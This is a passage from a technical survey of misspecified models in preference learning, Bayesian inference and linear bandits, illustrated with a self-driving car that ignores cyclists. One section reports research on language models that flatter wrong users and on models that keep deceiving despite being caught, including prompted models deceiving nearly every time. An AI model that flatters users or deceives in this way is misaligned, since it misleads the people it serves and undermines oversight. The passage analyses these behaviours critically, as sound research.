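Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, apply this to preference learning. They prove that the Bradley-Terry training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between true and predicted preference probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often people compared it, whichever option won, so pairs that nobody compared have no influence. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, converges to the same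 kind of limit.

The choice of pairs can even reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose β = 1 and passengers compare a ride at speed 0.4 with one at speed 0.8.

- In the first town, the discomforts are 0.8 and 1.6. Passengers prefer the slower ride 69% of the time, and the learned weight on speed is 2.
- In the second town, the discomforts are 1.4 and 0.8, because the slower ride passes close to a cyclist. Passengers prefer the slower ride only 35% of the time, and the learned weight is −1.5.
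- If half of the comparisons come from each town, passengers prefer the slower ride 52% of the time, and the learned weight is 0.22.

In the second town, the learner concludes that speed makes passengers more comfortable. Ratings of the same two rides gave a weight of 1.5 only because the model had no constant term, which forced its line through zero. With a constant term, ratings would also give −1.5, and the line would fit both rides perfectly.

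### When Bradley-Terry itself is wrong

Comparisons can also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model whatever the features, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues find that some set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly if, for a given prompt, the preferred responses are generated independently of the rejected ones. Each response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency among the preferred responses and its frequency among the rejected ones. Conversely, any preferences that fit Bradley-Terry could have been generated this way. If someone wrote each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, so Bradley-Terry may be wrong for that dataset.

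One test of the projection result used two datasets of synthetic preferences over 16 items. The first followed the Bradley-Terry model. The second was altered so that no set of scores could reproduce it, but its projection stayed the same.

| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of learned scores from the projection, Bradley-Terry data | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Distance of learned scores from the projection, altered data | 0.25 | 0.07 |
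| Average error in predicted probabilities, Bradley-Terry data | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Average error in predicted probabilities, altered data | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same target equally well with both datasets. But with the altered data, a thousand times more comparisons removed only about a third of the error in the probabilities. An engineer who checked only whether the scores had stabilized would have seen no difference between the two datasets.

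Pukdee and colleagues also trained a linear reward model on each of four public datasets, using 10,000 comparisons per dataset and fixed features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly, and the one trained on SHP ranked 78% correctly. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety, ranked 74% and 75% correctly. The researchers attribute much of the difference in accuracy to connectivity, a measure of how well the training pairs reveal the differences between candidate models that matter in the test. Connectivity was lowest for the two safety datasets. This is modest evidence for their explanation, since there are only four datasets and they also differ in their annotators and questions, but it is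 better evidence that the same features lead to noticeably different models when the data change.

One response is to choose the projection deliberately. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) do this for leaderboards that rank language models by human votes. They estimate the preference probabilities with a flexible method, then compute the scores that best fit the log-odds of those probabilities, giving every pair of models equal weight. The target scores therefore no longer depend on how often voters compared each pair, provided every pair had some chance of being compared.

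### Growing certain of a wrong answer

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, called the posterior, and updates it after every answer. Let w* be the projection, and write D(w) for the divergence between the truth and the model with weights w. After n answers, the odds of w against w* are roughly the initial odds times

exp(−n(D(w) − D(w*)))

Every other w has a larger divergence than w*, so its odds relative to w* shrink exponentially, at a rate that depends only on the difference between the two divergences. The posterior therefore concentrates on w* just as quickly when D(w*) is large, meaning that even the best model is far from the truth.

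Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the first general result of this kind. The posterior ends up inside a set that may contain several points, for instance when several models fit equally well, and it need not settle on one of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, so making a model more flexible does not by itself prevent this behaviour. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show with counterexamples that the result requires somewhat stricter conditions than its equivalent for a correct model. Linear Bradley-Terry models are a favourable case because their log-likelihood is concave in the weights. For concave log-likelihoods, Brunel (2026), in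 *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves that the posterior approaches a normal distribution even under misspecification, without the usual smoothness assumptions.

Suppose the ratings in the first town have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the learner starts with a weak prior. The learner's 95% interval for the controller with s = 0.5 and z = 0.5 is typically as follows.

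| Ratings | 95% interval | Contains the true value, 1.5? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 to 1.61 | yes |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.19 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.98 to 1.02 | no |

The interval is most honest when the learner has the least data.

The stated uncertainty can be wrong even about the projection. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior is centred on the projection but generally has the wrong width. In their example, the model assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1, but the true value is σ, so the learner's interval for the mean should be σ times as wide. With σ = 3, an interval that should contain the projection 95% of the time does so only 49% of the time. A standard correction, the sandwich estimator, fixes the width by measuring how much the data vary. It does not move the centre, so a corrected interval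 in the first town would still converge on 1.0.

### The argument that uncertainty is a safeguard

Designers often hope that a learner which tracks its uncertainty will be cautious where it might be wrong. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The learner keeps a probability for every setting of its parameters.
2. For each option, these probabilities give a range of plausible constraint values.
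3. If the range crosses the limit, the system asks a person or refuses the option.
4. If the learner's estimate for an option is badly wrong, the range for that option is wide.

If all four premises held, the system would rarely allow a forbidden option without asking. The first three describe the design, so an engineer can make them true, but the fourth is false when the model is misspecified.

The width of the range measures how much the plausible models in the class disagree. A well-specified class contains the true function, and as long as that function remains plausible, the range includes the true value, so a large error requires a wide range. In a misspecified class, the true function has a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise, so the plausible models can all agree on a wrong value. After 10,000 ratings in the first town, every plausible model puts the controller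 close to 1.0, and none of them has a term for cyclists.

If closeness varies a lot among rides at the same speed, the ratings will scatter. A learner that estimates this scatter and treats it as a risk will be more careful, which is an improvement. But most constraint learners, including Adaptive Constraint Learning, treat scatter as noise to average out. Estimating scatter also wouldn't help in the first town, where closeness never varies independently of speed, so the missing feature causes none.

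### Learners that choose their own data

So far the data came from a fixed source. A deployed system often learns from the options it chose itself, so its model affects the data that later update it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an example with two actions and a situation x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first action gives a reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The second always gives 0.5. The learner assumes that rewards are linear in x. If it tries the first action everywhere, the best-fitting line is −0.25 + 1.5x, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when x does, so the learner makes perfect decisions. It then takes the first action almost only when x is above 0.5, where the reward is always 1. The line fitted to those data is flat at 1, so the learner starts taking the first action everywhere. Its rewards fall, but its data cover the full range of x again, and the cycle repeats.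 In simulations of an algorithm called FALCON+, performance oscillated in this way, and the average loss fell at first and then began to rise.

Other learners do settle down, at a point where the model and the data support each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define such a point for economic agents. For a single agent, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a strategy with a belief that meets two conditions:

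- The strategy is optimal if the belief is true.
- The belief gives positive probability only to the models closest to the truth in KL divergence, where the average is over the data that the strategy produces.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist who assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, when the true relationship may be curved. The monopolist sees only the part of the curve around the prices it charges, and it uses the line it fits there to set its prices. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto note in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) that it does not always converge. Beliefs can also stay wrong even if the agent keeps experimenting, whereas a well-specified learner would eventually correct them.

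The self-driving car can reach such an equilibrium. Suppose that it always drives as fast as its model allows and refits the model to its latest rides. At any speed, half of the rides pass a cyclist with z = 0.4 and half pass nobody, so average discomfort is s + 0.4. At s = 1, the average rating is 1.4, the learned weight is 1.4, and the highest speed within the limit is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The next refit lowers the speed to 0.64, and further refits bring it toward 0.6. At 0.6, the model's prediction matches the average rating of 1.0, so refitting no longer changes the model, even though half of the rides at that speed have a discomfort of 1.4, above the limit of 1.0.

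### *Epistemic Traps*

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models, mainly to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with a false statement, which earns a reward with probability p_S, or correct it, which earns one with probability p_H. The agent's model has a single parameter θ, the chance of a reward for agreeing, and assumes that the chance for correcting is 1 − θ. The model therefore cannot represent a world in which users usually reward both.

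If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, its best-fitting parameter is

θ* = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The agent prefers to agree when θ* is above 0.5. It learns θ* = p_S if it always agrees and θ* = 1 − p_H if it always corrects, which leads to four main cases.

| p_S | p_H | θ* if it always agrees | θ* if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | corrects |
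| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | either one can persist |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | settles on neither |

An agent that estimated the two probabilities separately would end up correcting users in every row except the second. With the one-parameter model, correcting is the only possible outcome when p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below it. In the third row, an agent that starts out agreeing more than 80% of the time will keep agreeing, although correcting brings more reward.

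In a second model, an agent chooses whether to deceive and can only believe that its chance of being caught lies within a fixed interval. If the true chance is outside that interval, the agent comes to believe the chance is at the nearest endpoint. If deception is worthwhile even at the highest chance it can believe, the agent will keep deceiving however often it is caught.

These results are theorems about agents with the stated beliefs. Applying them to language models requires assuming that the models have such beliefs. The proofs do not show that a language model represents agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale, or that reinforcement learning updates the model's beliefs according to Bayes' rule.

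Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without training any of them. Each model made 50 consecutive choices between agreeing with the user and correcting them, with its last ten choices and rewards in the prompt. The results matched the four cases. The models mostly corrected users when only correcting was well rewarded and mostly agreed when only agreeing was. Outcomes varied widely when both were well rewarded, and the models switched most often when neither was. But a much simpler rule, repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure, would produce the same pattern. The experiment is therefore consistent with the one-parameter belief but is weak evidence for it.

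The deception experiment is further from the theory. Deception yielded 100 if it worked and −100 if it failed, while honesty always yielded 10, so honesty was better when the chance of being caught exceeded 45%. Xu and colleagues used system prompts to make the models overconfident or pessimistic about that chance. The overconfident models deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. This shows that an instruction can outweigh ten rounds of contrary evidence in the prompt. The experiment does not test whether training leaves models with limits of this kind on what they can believe.

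## How a small approximation error grows with the number of features

A small approximation error can lead to a much larger loss when there are many features. Suppose some linear function of the features comes within ε of the true value of every option. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) proved in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that, with some long feature lists, finding an option within about ε of the best still takes billions of queries. A practical number of queries can guarantee only an option within about ε√d of the best, where d is the number of features.

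In a simple version of the problem, there are k options, and some linear function w·x is within ε of the true value f*(x) for all of them. The learner knows every option's features and can query any option for its exact value. It must return an option whose value is within a tolerance t of the highest.

### Hiding one option among billions

Suppose one option is worth t, the others are worth 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Without features, it can only try options one at a time until it finds the valuable one. On average, it has to check about half of them.

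Features do not help in the following construction. One option has value t, and every other option has value 0. Each option has a feature vector of length 1, and any two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product between −ε/t and ε/t. The weights w are t times the vector of the valuable option. The linear function then gives exactly t for that option and a number between −ε and ε for every other option, so the approximation error is at most ε.

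The same feature vectors work whichever option is the valuable one, because only the weights change. The vectors therefore give no information about which option is valuable, and the learner still has to check about half of the options. Reversing the signs hides one forbidden option among allowed ones.

The remaining question is how many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into d dimensions. Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but a small tolerance changes this dramatically. Two random directions have an inner product larger than c in size with a probability of at most about 2 exp(−dc²/2). When d is large, almost every random pair is nearly perpendicular, and it takes exponentially many vectors before some pair fails. Setting c = ε/t, Lattimore and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the number of queries:

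½ exp( (d − 1)/8 × (ε/t)² )

With d = 801 and t = 2ε, the exponent is 100 × ¼ = 25, and the learner may need about 3.6 × 10¹⁰ queries. With d = 100 and the same t, the bound is only 11 queries, so the exponential growth matters mainly for long feature lists. The growth also disappears if the learner accepts a larger loss. At t = ε√d, the exponent is about 1/8 and the bound is less than one query.

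The idea comes from *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). In its example, an agent walks down a binary tree, turning left or right at each of H levels. One leaf holds a reward of 1, and the agent knows everything about the tree except which leaf that is. Linear functions of the agent's d features approximate all the relevant values with an error of order √(H/d), yet the agent may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H to find the reward. If the approximation were exact, an earlier algorithm by Wen and Van Roy would find it in a polynomial number of attempts. Du and colleagues add that the exponential bound also applies to neural networks, because they can represent linear functions.

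### What a few hundred queries can guarantee

The positive result depends on choosing the right options to query. A design gives each option x a share ρ(x) of the queries, with shares that add up to 1. The matrix

G = Σ ρ(x) x xᵀ

records how well the queries cover each direction in the feature space. For an option b, the number bᵀG⁻¹b measures the uncertainty of a least-squares estimate of its value, and it is large when the queries barely cover b's direction. A Kiefer-Wolfowitz design is the set of shares that makes the largest of these numbers, over all options, as small as possible. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which also underlies the d/m² bound for Adaptive Constraint Learning, says that this smallest maximum is exactly d, whatever the features are, as long as they span all d dimensions. Geometrically, the design picks extreme options, which lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid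 around zero that contains every feature vector.

An exact design may need up to d(d + 1)/2 different options, or 5,050 for d = 100. If the learner accepts a maximum of 2d instead of d, about 4d log log d + 16 options are enough, or 627 for d = 100.

The proof then takes six steps. The true value is f*(x) = w·x + e(x), where e(x) is the linear function's error and lies between −ε and ε.

1. The learner queries each option in the design once and fits weights by least squares, with each answer counting in proportion to its share: ŵ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(x) f*(x) x.
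2. Substitute w·x + e(x) for f*(x). The linear part gives back w exactly, so the error in the weights comes only from the missed part: ŵ − w = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(x) e(x) x.
3. For any option b, the prediction ŵ·b therefore differs from w·b by Σ ρ(x) e(x) bᵀG⁻¹x, which is at most ε × Σ ρ(x) |bᵀG⁻¹x|.
4. An average of absolute values is never larger than the square root of the average square. The average square here is Σ ρ(x)(bᵀG⁻¹x)², which simplifies to bᵀG⁻¹b and is at most 2d. The difference in step 3 is therefore at most ε√(2d).
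5. The true value of b can differ from w·b by another ε, so every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth.
6. The learner returns the option with the highest prediction. At worst, that prediction is too high by the amount in step 5 and the prediction for the true best option is too low by the same amount, so the loss is at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

The table shows what the two bounds give for ε = 0.01.

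| Features d | Largest possible loss | Queries that suffice | Queries that a loss within 0.02 can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 49 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 627 | 11 |
| 801 | 0.82 | 6,104 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ |

If values lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that allows a loss of up to 0.82 is very weak. The last row is also less contradictory than it looks, because in the construction with t = 2ε, the hidden option is worth only 0.02 more than the rest, so every option satisfies the looser guarantee.

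Steps 1 to 5 bound the error of every estimated value, whether or not the goal is to find the best option, so they apply to constraint values as well as rewards.

### How the errors add up

A small example shows where the factor √d comes from. Suppose there are 100 features and 101 rides. Each of the first 100 rides has a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The last ride has every feature equal to 0.1. Suppose also that the true discomfort is 0.01 above w·x for each of the first 100 rides and 0.01 below it for the last. No linear function has a smaller worst-case error than w·x on these rides, so ε = 0.01.

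A learner that queries the first 100 rides sets every weight 0.01 too high. On the last ride these errors add up to 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. The true discomfort is also 0.01 below w·x, so the prediction is wrong by 0.11, or eleven times ε.

Lattimore and colleagues also give a measure, λ, that an engineer can in principle compute from the feature list alone. Suppose the learner can query q options. For any choice of q options, there is a largest factor by which a linear function's size on some option can exceed its largest size on the queried ones. λ is the value of this factor when the learner picks the q options that make it smallest. No method with q queries can guarantee errors below ε(1 + λ) on every option, but a suitable method can guarantee any error bound above ε(1 + 2λ). In the example, with q = 100, λ is 10, so no method that skips one ride can guarantee errors below 0.11. A long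 list of features that mostly repeat each other can have a λ much smaller than √d.

When choices have consequences over time, the loss also depends on the discount factor γ. For reinforcement learning, Lattimore and colleagues prove a loss of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², and they believe nobody can improve the dependence on γ. With γ = 0.9, the extra factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100.

### Why average error stays small

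Ordinary prediction has no factor of √d. Suppose the learner sees n options drawn at random from some distribution, and its score is the average squared error on new options from the same distribution. Under standard conditions, that error is of order

d/n + ε²

As data accumulate, only ε² remains, because least squares minimizes this same average and the function w·x already keeps it at or below ε².

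In the example with 101 rides, a model that is exact on 100 of them and wrong by 0.11 on the last has a root mean square error of only 0.011, close to ε. But a system that picks the best option chooses the one with the most favourable prediction, so an option is more likely to be chosen if the model's error is in its favour. Once the system has chosen, only the error on that option matters, however rare such options were in the data.

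### Losses over many rounds

Many systems learn while they act, so every choice they make counts. Regret is the total reward a system loses by not choosing the best option in every round. When the rewards are exactly linear, good algorithms keep regret after T rounds to about d√T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. With an approximation error of ε, Lattimore and colleagues prove a regret bound with an extra term of about εT√d, so the average loss may never fall below about ε√d. They also show that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this kind. For some list of a million options with 801 features each, every algorithm loses at least 2.7ε per round on average over the first half million rounds.

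A single badly described option can cause this kind of failure. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) prove that any algorithm with regret of about d√T on every exactly linear problem will have regret that grows in proportion to T on some problem where only one option deviates from linearity.

The argument starts from an exactly linear problem with about √T options. Since the algorithm's regret is low, it chooses inferior options only about √T times in total. Those choices are spread over about √T inferior options, so it tries at least one of them only a handful of times, however large T is. If we raise that option's true reward until it is the best, and change nothing else, the algorithm still receives almost the same data because it almost never tries the option. It therefore has a substantial chance of behaving the same way as before. When it does, it misses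 the best option in nearly every round and loses a fixed amount each time.

The algorithm is efficient because it uses the features to dismiss options it has hardly tried, and this is also why it fails. Ghosh and colleagues propose first checking whether a linear fit to d options predicts the reward of one more. If the prediction is wrong, their algorithm ignores the features and learns about each option separately, with regret of about √(NT) for N options. The check works when most options deviate from the linear model, but it would usually miss a single deviating option.

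Human preferences can easily have this form, for example when one route among hundreds passes a beautiful lake and no feature records it. In this theorem, the deviating option is better than the model predicts, so the harm is a missed opportunity. If an option is worse than predicted, its ratings will show this, but only after a passenger has taken the ride.

### Whether the worst case is realistic

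All of the lower bounds come from problems constructed to be hard. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) objects that such bounds cannot explain why deep reinforcement learning succeeds at so many tasks with networks that only approximate the true values.

Du and colleagues argue that their example is not contrived, because random unit vectors can serve as its features and so almost any choice of features makes their tree hard to search. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, conclude instead that those features must be useless for finding the reward, since an engineer could generate them without knowing anything about it. But if a few features achieve a small error, they have to be informative.

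Van Roy and Dong turn this into conditions on ε√d. Hiding an option worth 1 among k options worth 0 requires ε√d to be at least √(8 ln k), which is 10.5 for a million options. With 100 features, ε would have to exceed 1, the full range of the rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly queries the option about which the remaining candidate weights disagree most. It guarantees a loss of at most 1/4 when ε√d is below 0.01, so with 100 features ε has to be below 0.001. The bound of Lattimore and colleagues raises this limit on ε to about 0.008. Neither paper settles what happens for a target loss of at most 1/4 when ε is too large for these guarantees but too small to hide the option.

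Van Roy and Dong are right that uninformative features drive the exponential bound. The √d in the upper bound is harder to dismiss, since the example with 101 rides uses ordinary features. However, that example requires the errors of the first 100 rides to add up in the same direction on the last ride. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel and total about 0.01 instead of 0.1.

Random signs still don't prevent large errors when there are many options to choose from. Suppose there are a million further rides whose features are each 0.1 or −0.1 at random. A typical prediction is then off by about 0.01, but the most overrated ride is overrated by about 0.05, and a system looking for the best ride is likely to favour overrated ones. A missing feature can also give the errors the same sign. If the engineers recorded all of the first 100 rides on roads with cyclists, every rating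 would be higher than the listed features explain.

Several papers identify conditions under which the amplification does no harm. They differ in how well they fit human constraints.

### A clear gap between the best option and the rest

Let Δ be the difference in value between the best option and the second best. If 2ε(1 + √(2d)) is smaller than Δ, the learner must have found the best option, since any other choice would lose at least Δ. With 100 features and ε = 0.01, this requires Δ to be more than 0.30.

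Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to noisy feedback and to sets of options that change from round to round. They prove that, with high probability, total regret stops growing if ε is below roughly Δ/√d. Their algorithm refits its model only after choosing an option whose value is still uncertain. This happens in only a limited number of rounds, so approximation errors cannot keep accumulating in the fit. In all other rounds, the possible loss is smaller than Δ, so it must be zero. On some problems above the threshold, no algorithm does substantially better than one that ignores the features.

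An experiment tested this on 100 synthetic options with d = 16 features, a gap Δ of about 0.18 and an approximation error of 0.02, which is below Δ/√d = 0.045. Over 10,000 rounds, the standard algorithm LinUCB, which picks the option with the highest plausible value, lost 405 in total. The proposed algorithm lost 236, and nothing in the last 1,000 rounds. But it needs a suitable threshold for what counts as uncertain, and setting the threshold too high raised its loss to about 1,790.

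In their test on real data, the algorithm had to pick the cat from a pair of photographs, one of a cat and one of a dog, using 512 features from a pretrained neural network. A correct choice earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the gap was 1 and Δ/√d was 0.044. To control the approximation error, the researchers kept only photographs that a fitted linear model scored accurately. Of 25,000 photographs, 19% were within 0.05 of their correct score and 15% were within 0.01, so most of the data violated the condition even with good features and the largest possible gap. When the researchers allowed errors up to 0.5, the algorithm could no longer match its earlier performance.

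Human constraints will often violate this assumption too. If speed and distance can vary continuously, the second-best ride is almost as good as the best, so the gap Δ between them is close to zero. A designer can create a gap by offering a few clearly different options, such as three driving styles, but with so few options it is easier to ask passengers about each one.

### Errors that shrink near the best option

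An error matters less on an option that is far worse than the best. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, therefore allow the approximation error to grow with an option's shortfall, which is the difference between the highest value f_max and the option's own value:

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ ρ × (f_max − f*(x)), with ρ < 1

The error can be large for a bad option but must be zero for the best one. The approximation always has the same best option as the truth, because any overestimate of a worse option is smaller than the amount by which that option falls short of the best. Liu and colleagues prove that unmodified LinUCB has regret of about √T under this condition.

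Liu and colleagues' proof requires a much smaller ρ than the definition allows, of order 1/(d√log T). With nine features, 10,000 rounds and the remaining constants set to 1, ρ must be below about 0.005, so the error on each option can be at most about half a percent of its shortfall. They conjecture that a better algorithm could handle any ρ below 1.

Even if they are right, we have no reason to expect errors to vanish at the best option when a feature is missing. Closeness to cyclists affects passengers on the best ride as much as on any other, and the fastest ride that a speed-only model allows may even pass closest to cyclists. Errors are more likely to vanish at the best option when the features are complete and the formula is slightly too simple, because an engineer can then fit a straight line closely to the region that matters.

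### Few relevant features

Dong and Yang (2023) show in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* that the factor √d can be removed if people care about only a small number s of the d listed features. Their algorithm starts with a list of candidates, each a set of s features with weights taken from a fine grid. It repeatedly queries an option on which two candidates disagree and discards a candidate that the answer contradicts. At the end, all predictions are within 4ε of the truth. The number of queries is of order (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d.

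For fixed s, the number of queries is polynomial in d, but it is still about 1.6 × 10¹¹, up to constant factors, when d = 100, s = 3 and ε = 0.01. A second algorithm fits the weights by least squares for each set of features instead of searching a grid. It needs about 530,000 queries, again up to constants, and its predictions are within 0.10 of the truth. The method of Lattimore and colleagues, which does not use sparsity, needs 627 queries, and its predictions are within 0.15 of the truth.

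Dong and Yang also prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with s if the tolerated loss grows more slowly than sε. If the learner accepts a loss of order sε or more, the number of queries needed can be polynomial in s and 1/ε. Lattimore and colleagues had been only "modestly optimistic" about sparsity, since sparsity helps little even when the model is exactly right.

Human constraints probably satisfy sparsity more often than the other conditions, because people tend to object to a few specific things. An engineer could therefore list hundreds of candidate features to make ε small and trust that only a few matter. But no passenger panel can answer half a million questions, and the method still works only if the few features that matter are on the list.

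### Wrong values and right choices

A model can also choose correctly when its values are badly wrong, as in the earlier example with true rewards of 20 and 18. Banerjee and Gopalan characterize all the cases in which this happens regardless of how often the learner samples each option. For each set of d options with linearly independent features, one weight vector reproduces their true values exactly. If all these vectors rank the true best option first, so does every least-squares fit, because its weights are a weighted average of these vectors.

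In these cases, LinUCB has regret of about √T however large the approximation error is, as long as small changes in the true values would not break the condition. The same holds for a simpler algorithm that usually picks the option with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. A larger gap between the best option and the others makes the condition more robust.

How common such cases are depends on the features. In the two-option example, with feature values 3 and 1, the condition holds if the first option is better and both rewards are positive, or if the second is better and both are negative. These cases cover a quarter of all directions in the plane of possible rewards. Checking the condition also requires the true value of every option, and an engineer who knew those values would not need a model. Even a correct ranking is not enough for constraints.

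### Finding every near-best option

A problem closer to constraint learning is to find all options whose value is within a fixed amount of the best. A drug company might want this list because some candidates will fail later for other reasons. The learner has to judge correctly whether each option is above or below a cut-off, much as a constraint learner does with a limit.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* that also depends on √d. It holds if every option's distance from the cut-off is more than 2√d times the approximation error. With an error of 0.01, the closest option must be more than 0.06 from the cut-off for nine features, and more than 0.20 for 100 features. The bound on the number of queries also rises, because it grows with the inverse square of the smallest distance m, which the proof replaces with m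 − 2ε√d, where ε is the approximation error. With nine features and a smallest distance of 0.1, this leaves 0.04, so the bound is about six times as high as it would be for an exactly linear model.

Options offered to people will often fail this condition. A designer who wants speed or low cost has reason to include options close to the limit, and a continuous speed setting will always produce some.

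If the learner knows an upper bound on the approximation error, it can widen each of its intervals by √d times that bound. Li and colleagues prove that it then needs no more rounds than under an exactly linear model. They argue that without such a bound, knowing that the model is misspecified is no more useful than having no features at all. Zhang and colleagues show that some algorithms can run without knowing ε or the gap Δ, but their guarantee still applies only if ε is small enough relative to Δ. An engineer who has overlooked cyclists cannot supply the bound or tell whether that condition holds.

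## How the error grows when decisions move away from the training data

The factor √d arises when a learner predicts options that nobody judged. Errors can also grow on options that people did judge, if those options were rare in the training data and become common in use. How much they grow depends on the density ratio C between use and training.

### Two models that tie in training

Suppose the true discomfort is 0.5 on every ride, 1% of the recorded rides took place at night, and the learner can choose between only two models. The steady model predicts 0.45 for every ride. The patchy model predicts 0.5 by day and 0 at night.

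| Model | Error by day (99% of rides) | Error at night (1%) | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Patchy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The two models have the same squared error in training. If the patchy model's error at night were 0.49 instead of 0.5, least squares with unlimited data would select the patchy model. Suppose the company then uses the software for a night taxi service, so that C = 100. The squared error in use would be almost 100 times the steady model's.

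Amortila and colleagues use this construction to prove that the squared error of least squares on new data can be arbitrarily close to Cε², even though the class contains a model with a squared error of ε². They call this misspecification amplification. With unlimited data, the squared error can't exceed Cε², because least squares keeps the average squared error in training at or below ε², and the move to new data multiplies the weight of any ride by at most C.

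Some obvious remedies don't solve the problem. If the learner can average the two models, the best fit gives each half the weight. The error at night is then 0.275, and the squared error is still 30 times that of the steady model. Minimizing the largest gap between predictions and ratings fails when ratings are noisy. If a quarter of passengers answer 1 and the rest answer 0, the true average is 0.25. But the largest gap is 0.75 for a prediction of 0.25 and only 0.5 for a prediction of 0.5, so the method chooses 0.5 however much data it has. Giving night rides more weight would work, but the engineer would have to know about the night service in advance.

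A missing feature by itself causes much less amplification than this. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any function of its listed features predicts the average discomfort of all rides that share the same features. The true values of those rides all lie within ε of some common value, so their average does too, and the prediction is never off by more than 2ε. For rides A and B, ε was 0.2, and the least-squares prediction of 0.84 was off by 0.36 for ride B, within the limit of 0.4. The squared error therefore grows at most fourfold, whatever C is. Larger factors require a model too rigid to fit each combination of features separately, such as a short weighted sum. But ε is usually large when an important feature is missing, so even a factor of four can make the predictions useless.

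C is also easy to underestimate when a feature is missing. If the share of rides near cyclists rises from 1% to 100% while speeds stay the same, C is 100, but an engineer who records only speed sees no change.

### Disagreement-based regression

The patchy model ties with the steady one only because it is slightly better by day, when both are good enough. Amortila and colleagues propose a method, disagreement-based regression, that ignores such small advantages:

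1. Choose a threshold τ of at least 3ε, which is 0.15 in the example.
2. Take a candidate model and a rival from the class, and keep only the rides on which their predictions differ by at least τ.
3. On those rides, add up the candidate's squared errors minus the rival's, and divide by the total number of rides in the data.
4. Repeat this with every rival. The candidate's score is the highest result.
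5. Return the candidate with the lowest score.

The steady and patchy models differ by 0.05 by day and 0.45 at night, so only the night rides count. On those rides, the patchy model's squared error is 0.2475 higher than the steady model's. Night rides are 1% of the data, so the patchy model's score is about 0.0025. The steady model's score is 0, from the comparison with itself, and the method returns the steady model.

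The proof compares each candidate with a model in the class that is within ε of the truth everywhere. A candidate is off from the truth by at least 2ε wherever it differs from this model by at least 3ε, so it loses the comparison there. Where the difference is smaller, the candidate is within 4ε of the truth, so ignoring those rides adds little error. With unlimited data, the squared error in use is at most 17ε², whatever C is. A variant lowers this to 10ε², but the rest of its error shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. The main guarantee therefore improves on the one for least squares only when C is above 17.

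C still affects how much data the method needs, because only 1% of the ratings show the patchy model's fault. With the example's numbers, the theorem guarantees that about 94,000 ratings are enough to rule out the patchy model with 95% confidence. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so the number actually needed is probably much lower.

Setting the threshold requires a bound on ε, but Amortila and colleagues give an extension that doesn't need one. It tries a series of thresholds, each twice the one before, and looks for the smallest threshold such that some model passes the comparison at that threshold and all larger ones. It then returns that model.

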